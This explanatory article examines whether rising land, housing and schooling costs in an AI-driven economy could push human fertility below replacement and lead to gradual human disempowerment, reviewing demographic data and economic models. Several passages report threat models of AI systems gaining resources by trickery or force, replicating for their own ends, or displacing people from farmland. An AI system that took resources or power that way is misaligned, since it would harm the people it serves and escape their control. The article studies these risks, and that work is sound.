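# Rising costs of raising children in an AI economy as a route to human population decline and disempowerment

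## Birth rates, replacement and what a child costs

A human population can shrink without war, famine or epidemic if people have too few children to replace themselves. According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), about two thirds of the world's people already live in countries where fertility is below replacement. A newer worry is that in an AI economy, where AI systems and robots do most of the work that people now do for pay, those systems and their owners might bid up the price of land, housing and schooling until couples settle for fewer children or none. Humanity would then dwindle over several generations without anyone using force, and it might lose control of the economy and the state along the way.

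### Measuring births

The usual measure of birth rates is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates at every age. Statisticians calculate it by adding up the births per woman at each age from 15 to 49 in a calendar year. If one woman in twenty gave birth at each of those 35 ages, the rate would be 1.75. The rate does not depend on how many young or old people a country has, so it can be compared across countries and over time. Its weakness is that no woman lives through all of one year's rates, because she reaches each age in a different year.

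Postponed births can badly distort the total fertility rate. Completed fertility avoids this problem because it measures how many children women born in a given year have had, on average, by the end of their childbearing years. But it cannot be known until those years are over. The series in Our World in Data's *Completed cohort fertility rate* ends with women born in 1974, and women who are 22 in 2026 will not have a final figure until about 2050. Any effect of AI on family size will therefore show up first in the total fertility rate.

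Suppose every woman in a country has two children, but over ten years women gradually shift to having them one year later. Those ten years then contain only nine years' worth of births. The total fertility rate averages 1.8 for the decade, although no woman has a smaller family, and it returns to 2 once the delay stops growing. Something similar happened on a larger scale in Czechia, where the most common age for giving birth rose from 23 in 1994 to 30 in 2024. The total fertility rate fell to nearly 1.1 in 1999 and climbed back to about 1.8 in 2021. The United Nations projects that Czech women born in 1984 will end up with nearly 1.7 children each, so the 1999 rate was too low by more than half a child as a forecast of their family size.

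Delayed childbearing does not fully explain low birth rates. In Japan, completed fertility, the average number of children women have over their lifetimes, fell from slightly more than 2.0 for women born in 1935 to 1.5 for those born in 1984. The United Nations now considers it almost certain that very low birth rates, if they last, lead to lower completed fertility, although some researchers once expected women who started late to catch up.

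Replacement fertility is the number of children per woman at which a generation replaces itself without migration, about 2.1 where few people die young. It is above 2 because each woman must, on average, have one daughter who survives to childbearing age. Around 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so women must average about 2.05 births to have one daughter each. Early deaths raise the figure to about 2.1, and it is higher where more girls die before adulthood.

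A rough rule follows for a population without migration:

size of the next generation ≈ (total fertility rate ÷ 2.1) × size of the last

If the birth rate stays at 1.4 children per woman, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before. With generations some 30 years apart, a country with 900,000 births a year would have about 600,000 after 30 years and 400,000 after 60. Its total population can still grow for decades after the birth rate drops below replacement if earlier generations were large.

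### Where births stand in 2026

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* has the latest official estimate of world fertility, 2.25 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.31 in 1990. The next revision is due in July 2027. *All countries*, a table by the French demographic institute INED that uses the same projections, gives 2.23 births per woman and a world population of 8.3 billion.

On the UN's central projection, the world's fertility rate falls to 2.1 births per woman only in 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it has probably fallen below replacement level already, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Economics of a Shrinking World*. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Their estimate for 2026 is about 2.2 or lower, as the Chinese news outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) reports in *新研究* (2026). The world's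 replacement level is not exactly 2.1, since death rates differ between regions, and if it is somewhat higher, a rate of 2.2 can already be too low. The UN's record gives some reason to lean towards the lower estimates, since its 2013 projection of 2.4 for 2024 was too high.

The United States had 3,606,400 births in 2025, 1 per cent fewer than the year before, according to the CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, calculated a record-low total fertility rate of 1.57 from the agency's provisional data.

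South Korea's fertility rate has moved the other way, from a very low base. It fell to 0.72 in 2023, then the lowest in the world, after eight years of decline in which house prices soared and more women took up paid work, according to The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026). It rose to 0.80 in 2025, with 254,300 births, according to the final figures in The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). Births in January and February 2026 were again 12 to 14 per cent higher than a year earlier. The state research institute KIHASA cites work that attributes the 2024 increase to a larger number of women in their early thirties and possibly to couples catching up on marriages and births they had put off during the pandemic. If so, part of the rebound is a smaller version of the Czech effect and is a weaker guide to how many children Korean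 women will end up having.

China's fertility rate is falling quickly. The UN put it at 1.01 for 2024, assuming 8.8 million births. Chinese officials recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, a fall of 17 per cent in one year, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Unless the number of women of childbearing age changed much, that implies a rate of roughly 0.9. Sub-Saharan Africa's rate is 4.26, still far above replacement but down from 6.06 in 1994.

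| Place | Total fertility rate | Fell below 2.1 in | Next generation as a multiple of the last | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2.25 (2024) | 2050 (projected) | about 1 | United Nations |
| United States | 1.57 (2025) | 1972 | 0.75 | To Vima |
| South Korea | 0.80 (2025) | 1984 | 0.38 | The Korea Times |
| China | 1.01 (2024) | 1991 | 0.48 | United Nations |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.26 (2024) | 2092 (projected) | at most 2.0 | United Nations |

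The dates in the middle column, all from the United Nations, matter most for an argument about AI because they show that the decline began half a century before modern AI, so AI cannot have started it. Japan dropped below 2.1 births per woman in 1957, and the United States in 1972. Nearly every member of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, is now below replacement. The open question is whether AI will deepen the decline or block a recovery.

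Official forecasters expect only a modest recovery in fertility. In the UN's central projection, South Korea reaches 1.06 births per woman by 2054, China 1.20 and the United States 1.64, and no country that was already below replacement by 1994 gets above 1.8. On present trends, many populations would therefore shrink even without AI, at least if there were no immigration. A claim about AI's effect on population has to be about how much AI changes that path.

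### Children as a choice under a budget

The idea that expensive housing or schooling could reduce births rests on a theory of the family that the American economist Gary Becker proposed in 1960. Becker treated children as one of many things that parents want and must find the means for. The theory assumes only that couples have limited money and time and take those limits into account, so it can apply even if they don't think of children as goods.

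Hannusch and Yum (2026), in *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice*, reduce the account to a few lines. Parents divide their time between paid work and raising children. They value both children and consumption, with a weight *k* on children and 1 − *k* on consumption. If *w* is what they could earn by working all the time, *m* the number of children they could raise by doing nothing else, and *b* a basic level of consumption that they have without paid work, the number of children they choose is

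n = k × m × (1 + b/w)

The wage is in the denominator, so better-paid parents have fewer children. If *k* is one half and *m* is four, a couple whose potential earnings are twice the basic level has three children, and a couple with double that has 2.5. A higher wage makes the family richer, which favours more children. It also raises the earnings that parents give up for every hour at home, which favours fewer, and in this version that effect is larger.

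Across groups of Americans born between 1828 and 1948, fertility fell as incomes rose, and within each group richer households had fewer children than poorer ones. But Hannusch and Yum point to exceptions in South Korea, where families with higher incomes have more children, and in research on very rich American households, which can pay others to look after their children.

In the formula above, time is the only cost. Parents also pay directly for the extra bedroom, the nursery and the school. Call this direct cost *p* per child and add it to the same budget, and the result becomes

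n = k × (w + b) ÷ (p + w/m)

The full price of a child is the direct costs plus the parents' forgone earnings. If the two parts are equal at first and direct costs then double while wages stay the same, the full price rises by half and the number of children falls by a third, for example from 2.1 to 1.4. The size of that fall depends on the model's assumption that couples devote a fixed share of their resources to children whatever the price. Real couples may respond much less, or more.

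The direction is more robust, and so is a second implication, that the choice hardly changes if wages and direct costs both double. In this model, high prices for homes and schools reduce births only when they rise faster than family incomes. A group is priced out of something when its cost rises relative to the group's income until the group buys less of it or none. The formula also shows how AI could push births both up and down at once. If machines drove wages down while families received money from some other source, the direct costs might rise, but parents would lose less pay for each hour at home with a child.

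Parents choose both how many children to have and how much to spend on each, and each choice changes the cost of the other. Becker and Gregg Lewis, and separately Robert Willis, worked this out in 1973. Economists use the word "quality" for what the spending is meant to achieve, mainly education and health, and don't mean it as a judgement on the child. A family with *n* children that spends *s* on each spends *s* × *n* in total. If a couple think a decent upbringing takes 10,000 dollars a year in school fees, a third child would cost them another 10,000 a year. If they decide it takes 15,000, the third child would cost more even though no school has raised its fees. Similarly, spending an extra 1,000 dollars per child costs parents of three 3,000 dollars and parents of one 1,000, so small families find it easier to spend more on each child. In Hannusch and Yum's version, rising wages lead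 parents to spend more on each child and to have fewer children.

Because of this trade-off, schooling can deter births even if fees stay the same, whereas housing can do so by getting more expensive. Parents may have fewer children if they come to believe that each child needs more schooling to have a chance in a labour market full of capable machines.

Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, start from Becker's framework of prices, income and opportunity costs. However, they attribute the recent decline in fertility chiefly to "shifting priorities" rather than household budgets, meaning that parenthood now has a lower place in adult life.

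### The claim as a chain

Put in order, the proposed route from AI to a smaller and weaker humanity runs as follows.

1. AI systems and their owners bid for things that families need, such as land, housing and good schooling, and the prices of these rise.
2. Family incomes, from wages, capital and transfers together, rise more slowly than those prices or fall.
3. Couples respond by having fewer children, and births stay below replacement for generations.
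4. The human population shrinks.
5. Human influence over the economy, culture and the state shrinks with it.

Some of these links are stronger than others. Given enough time, the fourth follows almost arithmetically from the third. The first and second must both hold, because more expensive land doesn't harm families whose incomes keep pace. Evidence for the chain would have to show that prices affect births enough to matter, and that AI raises those prices relative to incomes. Low fertility alone doesn't show this, because births in most rich countries already fit the third link for reasons unrelated to AI.

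The last of the five links connects the chain to gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small steps rather than a sudden AI takeover. This link follows least automatically from the others, because a small population could remain firmly in charge if it owned and directed its machines. Ten billion people could also lose influence by handing their work and decisions to AI systems, even if births did not fall.

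## The case that AI will price families out

No single author has made the full argument that AI will lead to fewer births. Anyone making it has to combine work on wages, land and political power by people who rarely mention children. A good starting point is why governments look after ordinary people at all.

### Why institutions look after people

Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and their co-authors took up that question in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever seeks power. It would be enough for machines to become the more competitive option in nearly every role people now fill.

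Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. In his view, states that allowed freedom, private property and self-determination did better because these were the best way to achieve growth.

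Once machines do the work and the fighting, that pressure disappears. A government could neglect schools or ignore voters without becoming poorer or weaker. Investors would see little return in people's skills. Citizens without jobs would have time to campaign for bigger state payments, and a strong motive, because those payments would be their only way to get richer. Duvenaud expects governments to find this hard to tolerate, and thinks countries that continue to give their citizens real power might fall behind those that don't.

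Parents depend on the state more than most adults do, for schools, child benefit and planning rules. States already support people who no longer work, especially pensioners, so they must have reasons other than needing those people's work. But they do this while other citizens still pay taxes and serve in the army, and nobody has seen how a state behaves when it doesn't need its citizens for either.

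Kulveit and co-authors distinguish two outcomes for people's access to resources. People might grow richer while controlling a shrinking part of the economy (relative disempowerment), or they might lose the means to get what they need (absolute disempowerment). Duvenaud is unsure about absolute disempowerment and told 80,000 Hours that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not live off some small rent forever. He compares their position to that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is less alarming because, by his account, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, though they became a small part of a much bigger economy.

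### Comfort first, scarcity later

Duvenaud expects the economy to change in two phases. In the first, which could last a long time, nearly all goods and services get much cheaper and better. People have lost much of their influence but hardly notice, because they live in what Duvenaud calls luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling in size. This phase would not price anyone out of having children, and some of what children need would cost less.

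The second phase begins when the machine economy has doubled so often that some basic resource becomes scarce, and people and machines compete for it. Duvenaud suggests land or power and has no firm view on which. As the computing equipment that a square kilometre could hold becomes more valuable, keeping that land as farmland or suburbs costs more. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, said that people may be much richer than today and still find that their incomes rise more slowly than the price of space, and Duvenaud agreed. Rising prices and lagging incomes are the first two links of the chain.

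How soon the second phase might arrive depends mostly on how fast electricity use grows. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that AI could raise that growth from 3 per cent a year to 15 per cent. Demand doubles about every 23 years at the lower rate and every five years at the higher one, so a thousandfold increase would take about 50 years instead of more than two centuries. Few industries have grown by 15 per cent a year for that long, and a lack of power stations or grid connections could slow growth well before the planet's limits did. Still, if the higher rate held, children born in 2026 could be middle-aged when the second phase begins.

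Duvenaud argues that owning a home might not protect a family, because owners still pay property tax, and people already praise such taxes for getting older owners out of houses bigger than they need. Suppose a family pays 1 per cent of its land's value each year. If the land becomes a hundred times as valuable and the family's income only ten times as large, the tax takes ten times as large a share of its income. Public opinion might also turn against the family. Duvenaud imagines a future in which a few people living on an acre of land look "criminally decadent", because the same acre could support millions of artificial minds that others consider more deserving.

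Wiblin objected that Earth holds a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so AI systems could easily leave people a large part of the planet and expand elsewhere. Duvenaud replied that someone has to be able to promise this and keep the promise. A single government might protect a forest full of monkeys next to a growing city, but if the city grows plot by plot with nobody in charge, some neighbour always gains from taking the next piece of forest. The disagreement is over whether the world can coordinate before people lose the power to influence the terms, and Duvenaud admits that nobody knows.

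Duvenaud also doesn't expect this slow process to run to its end. He thinks it more likely that people will gradually lose some influence before something faster happens, such as a coup by whoever controls an automated army. A decline in births takes generations, so disempowerment through falling births would require the slow process to last longer than he expects.

### A model with two populations

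The economist Anton Korinek had put the competition for land into equations several years earlier. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and intelligent machines in the same way. Both supply labour, and both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply. The equations make no distinction between the food people need and the electricity machines need.

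Output *Y* comes from human labour *L*ₕ, machine labour *L*ₘ and something in fixed supply, *T*, such as land or energy. In the simplest version,

Y = T^α × (Aₕ × Lₕ + Aₘ × Lₘ)^(1−α)

*A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are the amounts of work that one unit of each population can do, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of *T*. Because the formula adds the two kinds of labour, machines can replace people at any task. Because *T* never grows, output less than doubles when both kinds of labour double.

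Each population then grows or shrinks according to what its members get. If *x* is the amount of resources per person or per machine, then

next period's population = G(x) × this period's population

with a separate growth function *G* for people and for machines. A population grows when *G* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Korinek calls the amount at which *G* equals exactly 1 the subsistence level, *s*. The name is a little misleading, because people who receive less than *s* need not be starving. They are just not replacing themselves.

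In a steady state both populations receive exactly their subsistence level, and together they use up everything the economy produces:

sₕ × Lₕ + sₘ × Lₘ = Y

Korinek uses the term "Malthusian frontier" for the efficient combinations of people and machines that satisfy this equation. It is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until there is barely enough to live on.

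In an example with invented numbers, α is one half, *T* is 1, every person and every machine needs 0.1 units of output to replace itself, and a machine does six times the work of a person. Without machines, this economy can sustain 100 people. With machines, the number depends on who gets the land rent (the payment for using a site, excluding any buildings on it).

| Share of land rent that goes to people | People sustained | Machines sustained |
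|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 120 |
| Half | 129 | 331 |
| 36 per cent | 100 | 400 |
| A tenth | 31 | 541 |
| None | 0 | 600 |

If people own everything, the economy in this example supports 80 per cent more people with machines than without them. Korinek proves more generally that once machines are productive enough to cover their upkeep, the largest sustainable human population is one that uses them. But in the example, wages cover only a sixth of what people need even when they own all the land, and rent from the land covers the rest. People who lose land can't make up the lost rent by working, and if they lose all their land, their wages come to a twelfth of what they need to replace themselves.

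Korinek then asks what happens if machines keep getting more productive. Human wages and population both fall towards zero, a result he calls the "iron law of population", with three exceptions. People are safe if machines never own any property, if machines have no use for the fixed resources that go into human goods, or if machines need something that only human labour can provide. The second exception is important for land, because solar panels and computers that stood only in deserts or in orbit would not compete with homes and farms.

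In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), a more general version from later that year, Korinek considers how machines might gain control of resources. They could do so within ordinary property law by being more productive or more patient than people, or outside it by trickery or force. Possible protections include a guaranteed subsistence income and a "human reservation" (property rights set aside for people). A Darden School of Business article, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, quotes him as saying that such an economy could run "by the machines and for the machines", with no need for human customers.

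Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful, because AI systems own nothing today and their earnings go to people and companies. Korinek answers that large technology companies already behave somewhat like his machines, because they spend ever more on improving themselves while their shareholders have little control. This makes the model easier to apply to the present, but it also means the conflict is again between groups of people.

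The model's other assumption, also found in Malthus, is that human numbers rise when people have more resources and fall when they have less. This is a bigger problem for an argument about births, because births have mostly fallen as incomes rose. The model can apply to births only if the subsistence level means whatever couples believe a family requires, and if that standard rises over time. By that definition, people in most rich countries are already below the subsistence level.

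Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a different link between human and AI populations. In their model, people repair AI systems after large failures and may favour those that have been helpful. This gives helpful systems an advantage, as long as AI needs the repairs and people can tell which systems have helped. The human population grows when AI activity benefits people and shrinks when it serves only AI's own replication. If AI can recover without human help, the advantage of being helpful fades, and the human population can fall to zero. Decline leads to further decline, because fewer people can offer less help and so have less influence over how AI behaves. If AI cannot recover alone, it declines along with the human population, which never disappears entirely. The model doesn't include prices, and Lo and Zhao assume the harm to human growth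 instead of deriving it. But it does suggest how population decline could itself cause a loss of influence, the last step in the route from rising costs to disempowerment.

### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett made a narrower argument in a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI: AI could push human wages below subsistence, meaning that a full-time worker could not buy enough food. He treats AI that can do every job as an enormous addition to the labour force. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker would add to output. If billions of artificial workers are already doing nearly everything worth doing, one more person adds very little.

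Korinek's production function can be used to work this out. The human wage is

w = (1−α) × Aₕ × (T ÷ E)^α

where *E* is all the labour in the economy, human and machine, measured by how much work it does. Suppose that the owners of land and other fixed resources receive a fifth of all income, and that *E* rises a thousandfold. The wage then falls to a quarter of what it was, while the rent on a given piece of land becomes about 250 times as high. A day's pay buys a thousandth of the land it used to.

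Better technology could prevent the fall in wages. If inventions made the whole economy four times as productive, workers in this example would earn as much as before. But land rent would also rise fourfold, so a day's pay would still buy only a thousandth as much land as it did before. In this simple economy, technical progress can keep people who live on wages fed without making it any easier for them to afford a bigger home. People who own land or shares in AI companies could end up much better off. The formula cannot show how land's share of total income would change, because it keeps that share fixed.

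Barnett's conclusion requires that machines can replace people in practically every job, that their numbers grow much faster than land and other limited resources, and that technical progress eventually becomes too slow to make up for the crowding. Barnett expects this slowdown because he thinks there are limits to what anyone can invent. If output doubles whenever people, machines and equipment all double, there is no crowding and wages need not fall. Natural resources currently earn a fairly small share of income, so the effect would probably be weak at first and grow as the machine economy filled the planet, which fits Duvenaud's timing.

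The economists Trammell and Korinek are less sure whether wages would rise or fall. They review research on an economy where machines can do essentially all work, and conclude that the direction depends on returns to scale, how important natural resources are and which kinds of technology improve. They are more confident that labour would receive a much smaller share of income.

Barnett accepts the principle of comparative advantage, often cited as a reason people will always have work, but points out that it doesn't guarantee any minimum wage. The principle is that trade benefits both partners even when one is better at everything. The essay *On comparative advantage and AGI* illustrates Barnett's point with horses, which people still keep, mostly for pleasure, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Duvenaud adds that even a very cheap worker may not be worth the costs and risks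 of hiring a person.

Barnett's article is only about wages. He is optimistic about living standards and thinks people could live comfortably on investments, welfare payments and charity. He does not expect humanity to dwindle. His argument matters here because, if he is right, families would lose wages as a source of income and have to depend on the others.

### Surviving and affording a child

Most of these accounts of how things might go badly involve adults who can't get food, space or energy for themselves. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a stark version in which it becomes more profitable, in region after region, to cover farmland with solar panels and other machine infrastructure than to grow crops. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining people die, many of them from hunger. But a population can shrink to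 nothing under much milder conditions, because couples will have trouble affording children long before they have trouble affording food.

Suppose couples have an income of 100 and need 40 for themselves and 25 for each child. They can afford 2.4 children on average, slightly more than replacement. Now suppose all these costs rise relative to their income.

| Rise in costs relative to income | Cost of the couple's own needs | Cost per child | Children they can afford |
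|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 | 2.4 |
| 8 per cent | 43 | 27 | 2.1 |
| 50 per cent | 60 | 37.5 | 1.1 |
| 150 per cent | 100 | 62.5 | 0 |

If costs rise by 8 per cent, couples can afford only enough children to replace themselves. Their own survival is in danger only if costs rise by more than 150 per cent. Between those two points, every adult survives but the population shrinks. Real couples would probably have fewer children than this, because few are willing to spend everything beyond their basic needs on them.

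Governments would also face more political pressure to feed adults than to help couples have children. Hungry adults protest, and a government that wants peace will feed them, but couples who wanted a second child and don't have one rarely protest, and many may see stopping at one as a private decision. A basic income that covered an adult's food and rent could therefore prevent starvation indefinitely and still leave births far below replacement.

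None of these writers argues that rising costs will reduce births. Kulveit and his co-authors explain why institutions might stop providing for people, Duvenaud explains why land or power might become scarce for them, and Barnett writes about pay. Korinek comes closest. In his model, the human population falls when people receive too little, but he does not say whether this happens through early deaths or fewer births. The claim that expensive land leads to smaller families extends their work, and it depends on evidence about how couples respond to prices, which none of them examines.

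When children came up in the 80,000 Hours interview, the speakers worried that people would have too many. Wiblin pointed out that under a universal basic income every child would be a cost to everyone else, since it would never grow up to earn anything, and that the state would probably have to limit family size or restrict which new people qualify for the income. Duvenaud agreed that unlimited reproduction would be unstable in the long run. He also feared a world where each group must have as many children as possible to keep its share of the payments.

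A basic income could raise or lower births, depending on its design. If it paid for each person, including children, and kept up with housing prices, it would remove most of the financial obstacle to having children and might even reward large families. A payment to adults alone would leave that obstacle in place. A legal cap on family size would hold births down even if prices were low.

### Who would own the machines

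Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, disputes the economic part of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if human labour becomes worthless, people will still own the capital, and their AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to people. If they do earn wages, competition will probably drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because anyone can make more copies. And if AI wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent and hand out the money.

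Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are really cases of either misalignment, where AI systems pursue aims people would reject, or a small number of people ending up with nearly all the power. He guesses that everyone losing control despite AI being aligned is ten times less likely than either. He also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from AI, once people see it coming.

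Kulveit replied in the comments that the argument doesn't require AI to be misaligned in the usual sense. AI systems could do what their developers want and still serve companies and ministries, whose interests differ from those of the people nominally in charge. He also argued that owning a slice of the whole economy is hard while technology is changing it radically, because the most valuable firms of the future may not be in anyone's index fund yet. He added that property rights and taxes exist only as long as a state enforces them, and that money can be collected in someone's name without that person having any say over it. For example, the British tax office works in the name of the king, who has no control over the revenue.

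Davidson wondered why the state would matter more than it does now, given that it already protects all property. A commenter standing in for Kulveit answered that wages work as insurance. Someone who loses all their savings today can limit the damage by going back to work. A pensioner who loses their pension may starve, and everyone would face the same risk if nobody could earn a living by working.

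The commenter added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, and so were missing one of the largest increases in wealth in history. Others pointed out that AI systems faced the same barriers. If so, the gains would go to a minority of well-placed people, as Davidson had said.

This dispute matters less for births than for who rules. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital. A young couple who lose a plot of land to a data centre are priced out whether the data centre's owner is a billionaire or an AI system that answers to no one. The first four links of the chain could therefore hold in a world that Davidson considers likely. Only the last link would change, because some people would still hold power as the population shrank.

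Davidson's stronger point is that helping would be very cheap. In a later exchange, one commenter predicted that people without wealth would soon be competing with beings that are more productive and can multiply much faster. The commenter conceded that states or the very rich could keep humanity going with a small part of their fortunes, so long as human reproduction stayed slow, but expected them to prefer other uses for the resources. Davidson replied that it would be very cheap to support everyone now alive and allow up to eight babies per person, though stricter limits would be necessary in the longer run. If he is right about the cost, families in an AI economy would be priced out only if the people or institutions holding the wealth chose not to pay for them.

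## The case that priorities, not prices, drive the decline

Several economists who study low fertility think parenthood has lost its central place in adult life as young adults have come to care more about other things. They think this shift matters much more than the cost of homes and schools. If they are right, cheap support for families would do little to raise births, and the population could shrink even if AI made children affordable for every couple.

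### Parenthood as one option among many

In their account of "shifting priorities", Kearney and Levine extend Becker's model to include the environment in which each cohort grows up. Norms about work, parenting, gender roles and leisure change from one generation to the next, as do the available ways to spend free time. These changes shape how young adults plan their lives, often before they have considered the cost of childcare.

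In the earlier formula for the number of children a couple chooses, this roughly means that *k*, the weight on children, changes from one cohort to the next. If *k* falls by a third, so does the number of children, say from 2.1 to 1.4, even if prices stay the same. Besides this change of taste, Kearney and Levine have in mind that travel, careers, hobbies and online entertainment have become better or easier to get, so parents give up more when they have a child even if the child costs no more money.

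Kearney and Levine's main evidence comes from following women by year of birth. *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (Kearney and Levine, 2026) reports that women in the United States born between 1973 and 1977 had 2.21 children on average by their mid-forties, and that later cohorts have had progressively fewer by the same ages. A recession or a jump in rents, by contrast, should lower births among women of all ages at once, and births should recover when it ends. *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations*, an NBER summary of their research, reports that the share of women without children at 30 has risen to nearly half or more among the youngest cohorts in every country they studied. Some of these women will have children later, but Kearney and Levine doubt that enough will to close the gap.

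This pattern rules out a brief rise in costs as the main cause, but not a long one. If housing took a larger share of young people's income every decade, each cohort would start adult life with less affordable housing than the last and would have fewer children at every age. Kearney and Levine accept that large and lasting changes in prices might alter people's plans. The rise in land prices that some fear from AI would be lasting, so the cohort evidence is a weak argument against the idea that it would reduce births.

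Surveys give more direct evidence about priorities. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll that Kearney and Levine cite, 71 per cent of American adults said an enjoyable career was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life. The figure was 61 per cent for close friends and only 26 per cent for having children.

*Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) tracks changes in attitudes by comparing answers to the same cross-national surveys about ten years apart. Between 2012 and 2022, the number of children that people considered ideal fell from 2.42 to 2.31. Over a similar period, the share who intended to have a child within three years fell from 28 to 21 per cent. The paper also estimates how much of each decline was associated with changes in particular attitudes. The largest contributor to the fall in intentions was that fewer people believed men or women need children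 to lead a fulfilled life. More people also thought that children interfere with their parents' freedom, and more approved of mothers of young children going out to work.

The ideal family size fell by about 5 per cent and is still above replacement, while intentions to have a child soon fell by a quarter. People who like the idea of two children but have no plans for one may lack money, time or a partner, and some are only waiting. This kind of calculation also can't establish that attitudes changed first. A couple who gave up on having a child because they could not afford one may then come to believe that nobody needs children to be happy.

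Television provides cleaner evidence that norms can matter by themselves, because the programmes studied didn't change what a child costs. Kearney and Levine cite research that links Brazilian soap operas about small families to lower fertility, and an American reality series about teenage mothers to fewer births.

### Careers and dependable fathers

Claudia Goldin, who won the 2023 Nobel prize in economics for her work on women in the labour market, puts more weight on what women stand to lose by having children. In *The Downside of Fertility* (2025), she argues that births fell as women gained control over their education, work and fertility while many men kept to the older division of labour at home, which gave women with careers good reason to hesitate about having children.

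Her model makes the hesitation precise. A woman with a degree can earn *g*, and a woman without one earns *w*. After having a child, the graduate keeps her better-paid job only if the father does his share of the care. Otherwise her pay drops to *w*. She cannot tell in advance what kind of father a man will be, but she knows the share of men, *d*, who turn out to be dependable. If having a child is worth *v* to her, in the same units as pay, she has one only when

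d > 1 − v ÷ (g − w)

Suppose that *w* is 30, *g* is 90 and *v* is 15. A graduate then has a child only if more than three quarters of men are dependable. If graduate pay rises to 105, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. If only 70 per cent of men are dependable, no graduates have children, even those whose husbands would have done their share, because these men cannot prove it beforehand. Women without degrees have no career to lose in this model, so they all have children.

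Goldin's history of the United States starts with the contraceptive pill. Until 1972, half of the American women graduates who married did so by about age 23. Once young single women could get the pill, they married later, and many more of them trained as lawyers and doctors. Graduates born in 1948 had an average of 1.64 children, so very small families among educated women are not new.

Childlessness among American women graduates peaked at 28 per cent for those born in 1955 and fell to 17.5 per cent for those born in 1974. Goldin suspects that the earlier women waited until it was too late to conceive and that later women learned from this. A cohort with many childless women at 30 can therefore still end up with more mothers than the one before it. However, Goldin also reports that childlessness has risen again among women who recently turned 40.

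The model may also help explain the very low birth rates in countries such as South Korea, Italy and Spain. Goldin points out that the economies of today's lowest-fertility countries grew very quickly in the 1960s and 1970s after long stagnation, while beliefs and traditions changed more slowly. She accepts that housing costs have reduced births in Asia, and that competition over education has done so there and elsewhere, but finds neither as widespread as women's greater autonomy. However, Fernández and colleagues found that changes in who does the housework, and growing conflict between work and family, contributed little to the recent fall in the number of children people want, which counts against her mechanism.

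Goldin's account is partly about prices, because the pay a mother risks losing is part of what a child costs. It therefore implies that AI could raise births by making careers less valuable. If machines took over most graduate jobs, the gap between *g* and *w* would narrow, and once it was smaller than *v*, every woman in the model would have a child, no matter how few men were dependable.

### A decline that reached poorer countries

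Both accounts were built mainly on rich countries, but much of the recent decline has happened elsewhere. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) studied 236 countries and territories from 1950 onwards with a single-factor model, which splits each country's fertility into its response to one worldwide influence and a trend of its own. The worldwide part peaked in 1978. Today's decline comes from the national trends, of which 219 are negative and none is levelling off.

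Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the fall in fertility is mainly in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling. Tokyo now has a higher fertility rate than Mexico City, Bogotá or Santiago, according to Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. House prices in rich cities and the careers of women with law degrees do not easily explain this pattern. But the fall among poorer women could also mean that affordability matters, since they have the least money to spare. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect richer and better educated people to have more children than others in the same country, which is what an affordability problem would produce.

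They consider three popular explanations for the decline. In their reading, smartphones did more to speed it up than to cause it. Housing prices have an ambiguous effect because they make owners richer and renters poorer. That leaves changing preferences and norms, which they accept "more by elimination than by conviction".

Their own conjecture is that modernity itself is the cause. In a society of large organisations and formal credentials, having a third child requires a large sacrifice, while having none requires little. Because people can only have whole numbers of children, small changes in behaviour can then move the average a long way. In a group of 100 women where 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three, the average is 1.8. If the mothers of three had stopped at two, and 15 of the mothers of two had had no children, the average would be 1.3, though more than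 half of the women would still have two children.

This is only partly a theory about priorities, because "expensive" and "cheap" describe costs, even if those costs are mostly time and lost opportunities. Its forecast is bleak. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect East Asia to stay near 1 child per woman and Latin America to settle at about 1.2, while northern Europe might hold at 1.5. They add that AI could change all of this, but they don't say in which direction.

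### What smartphones did to births

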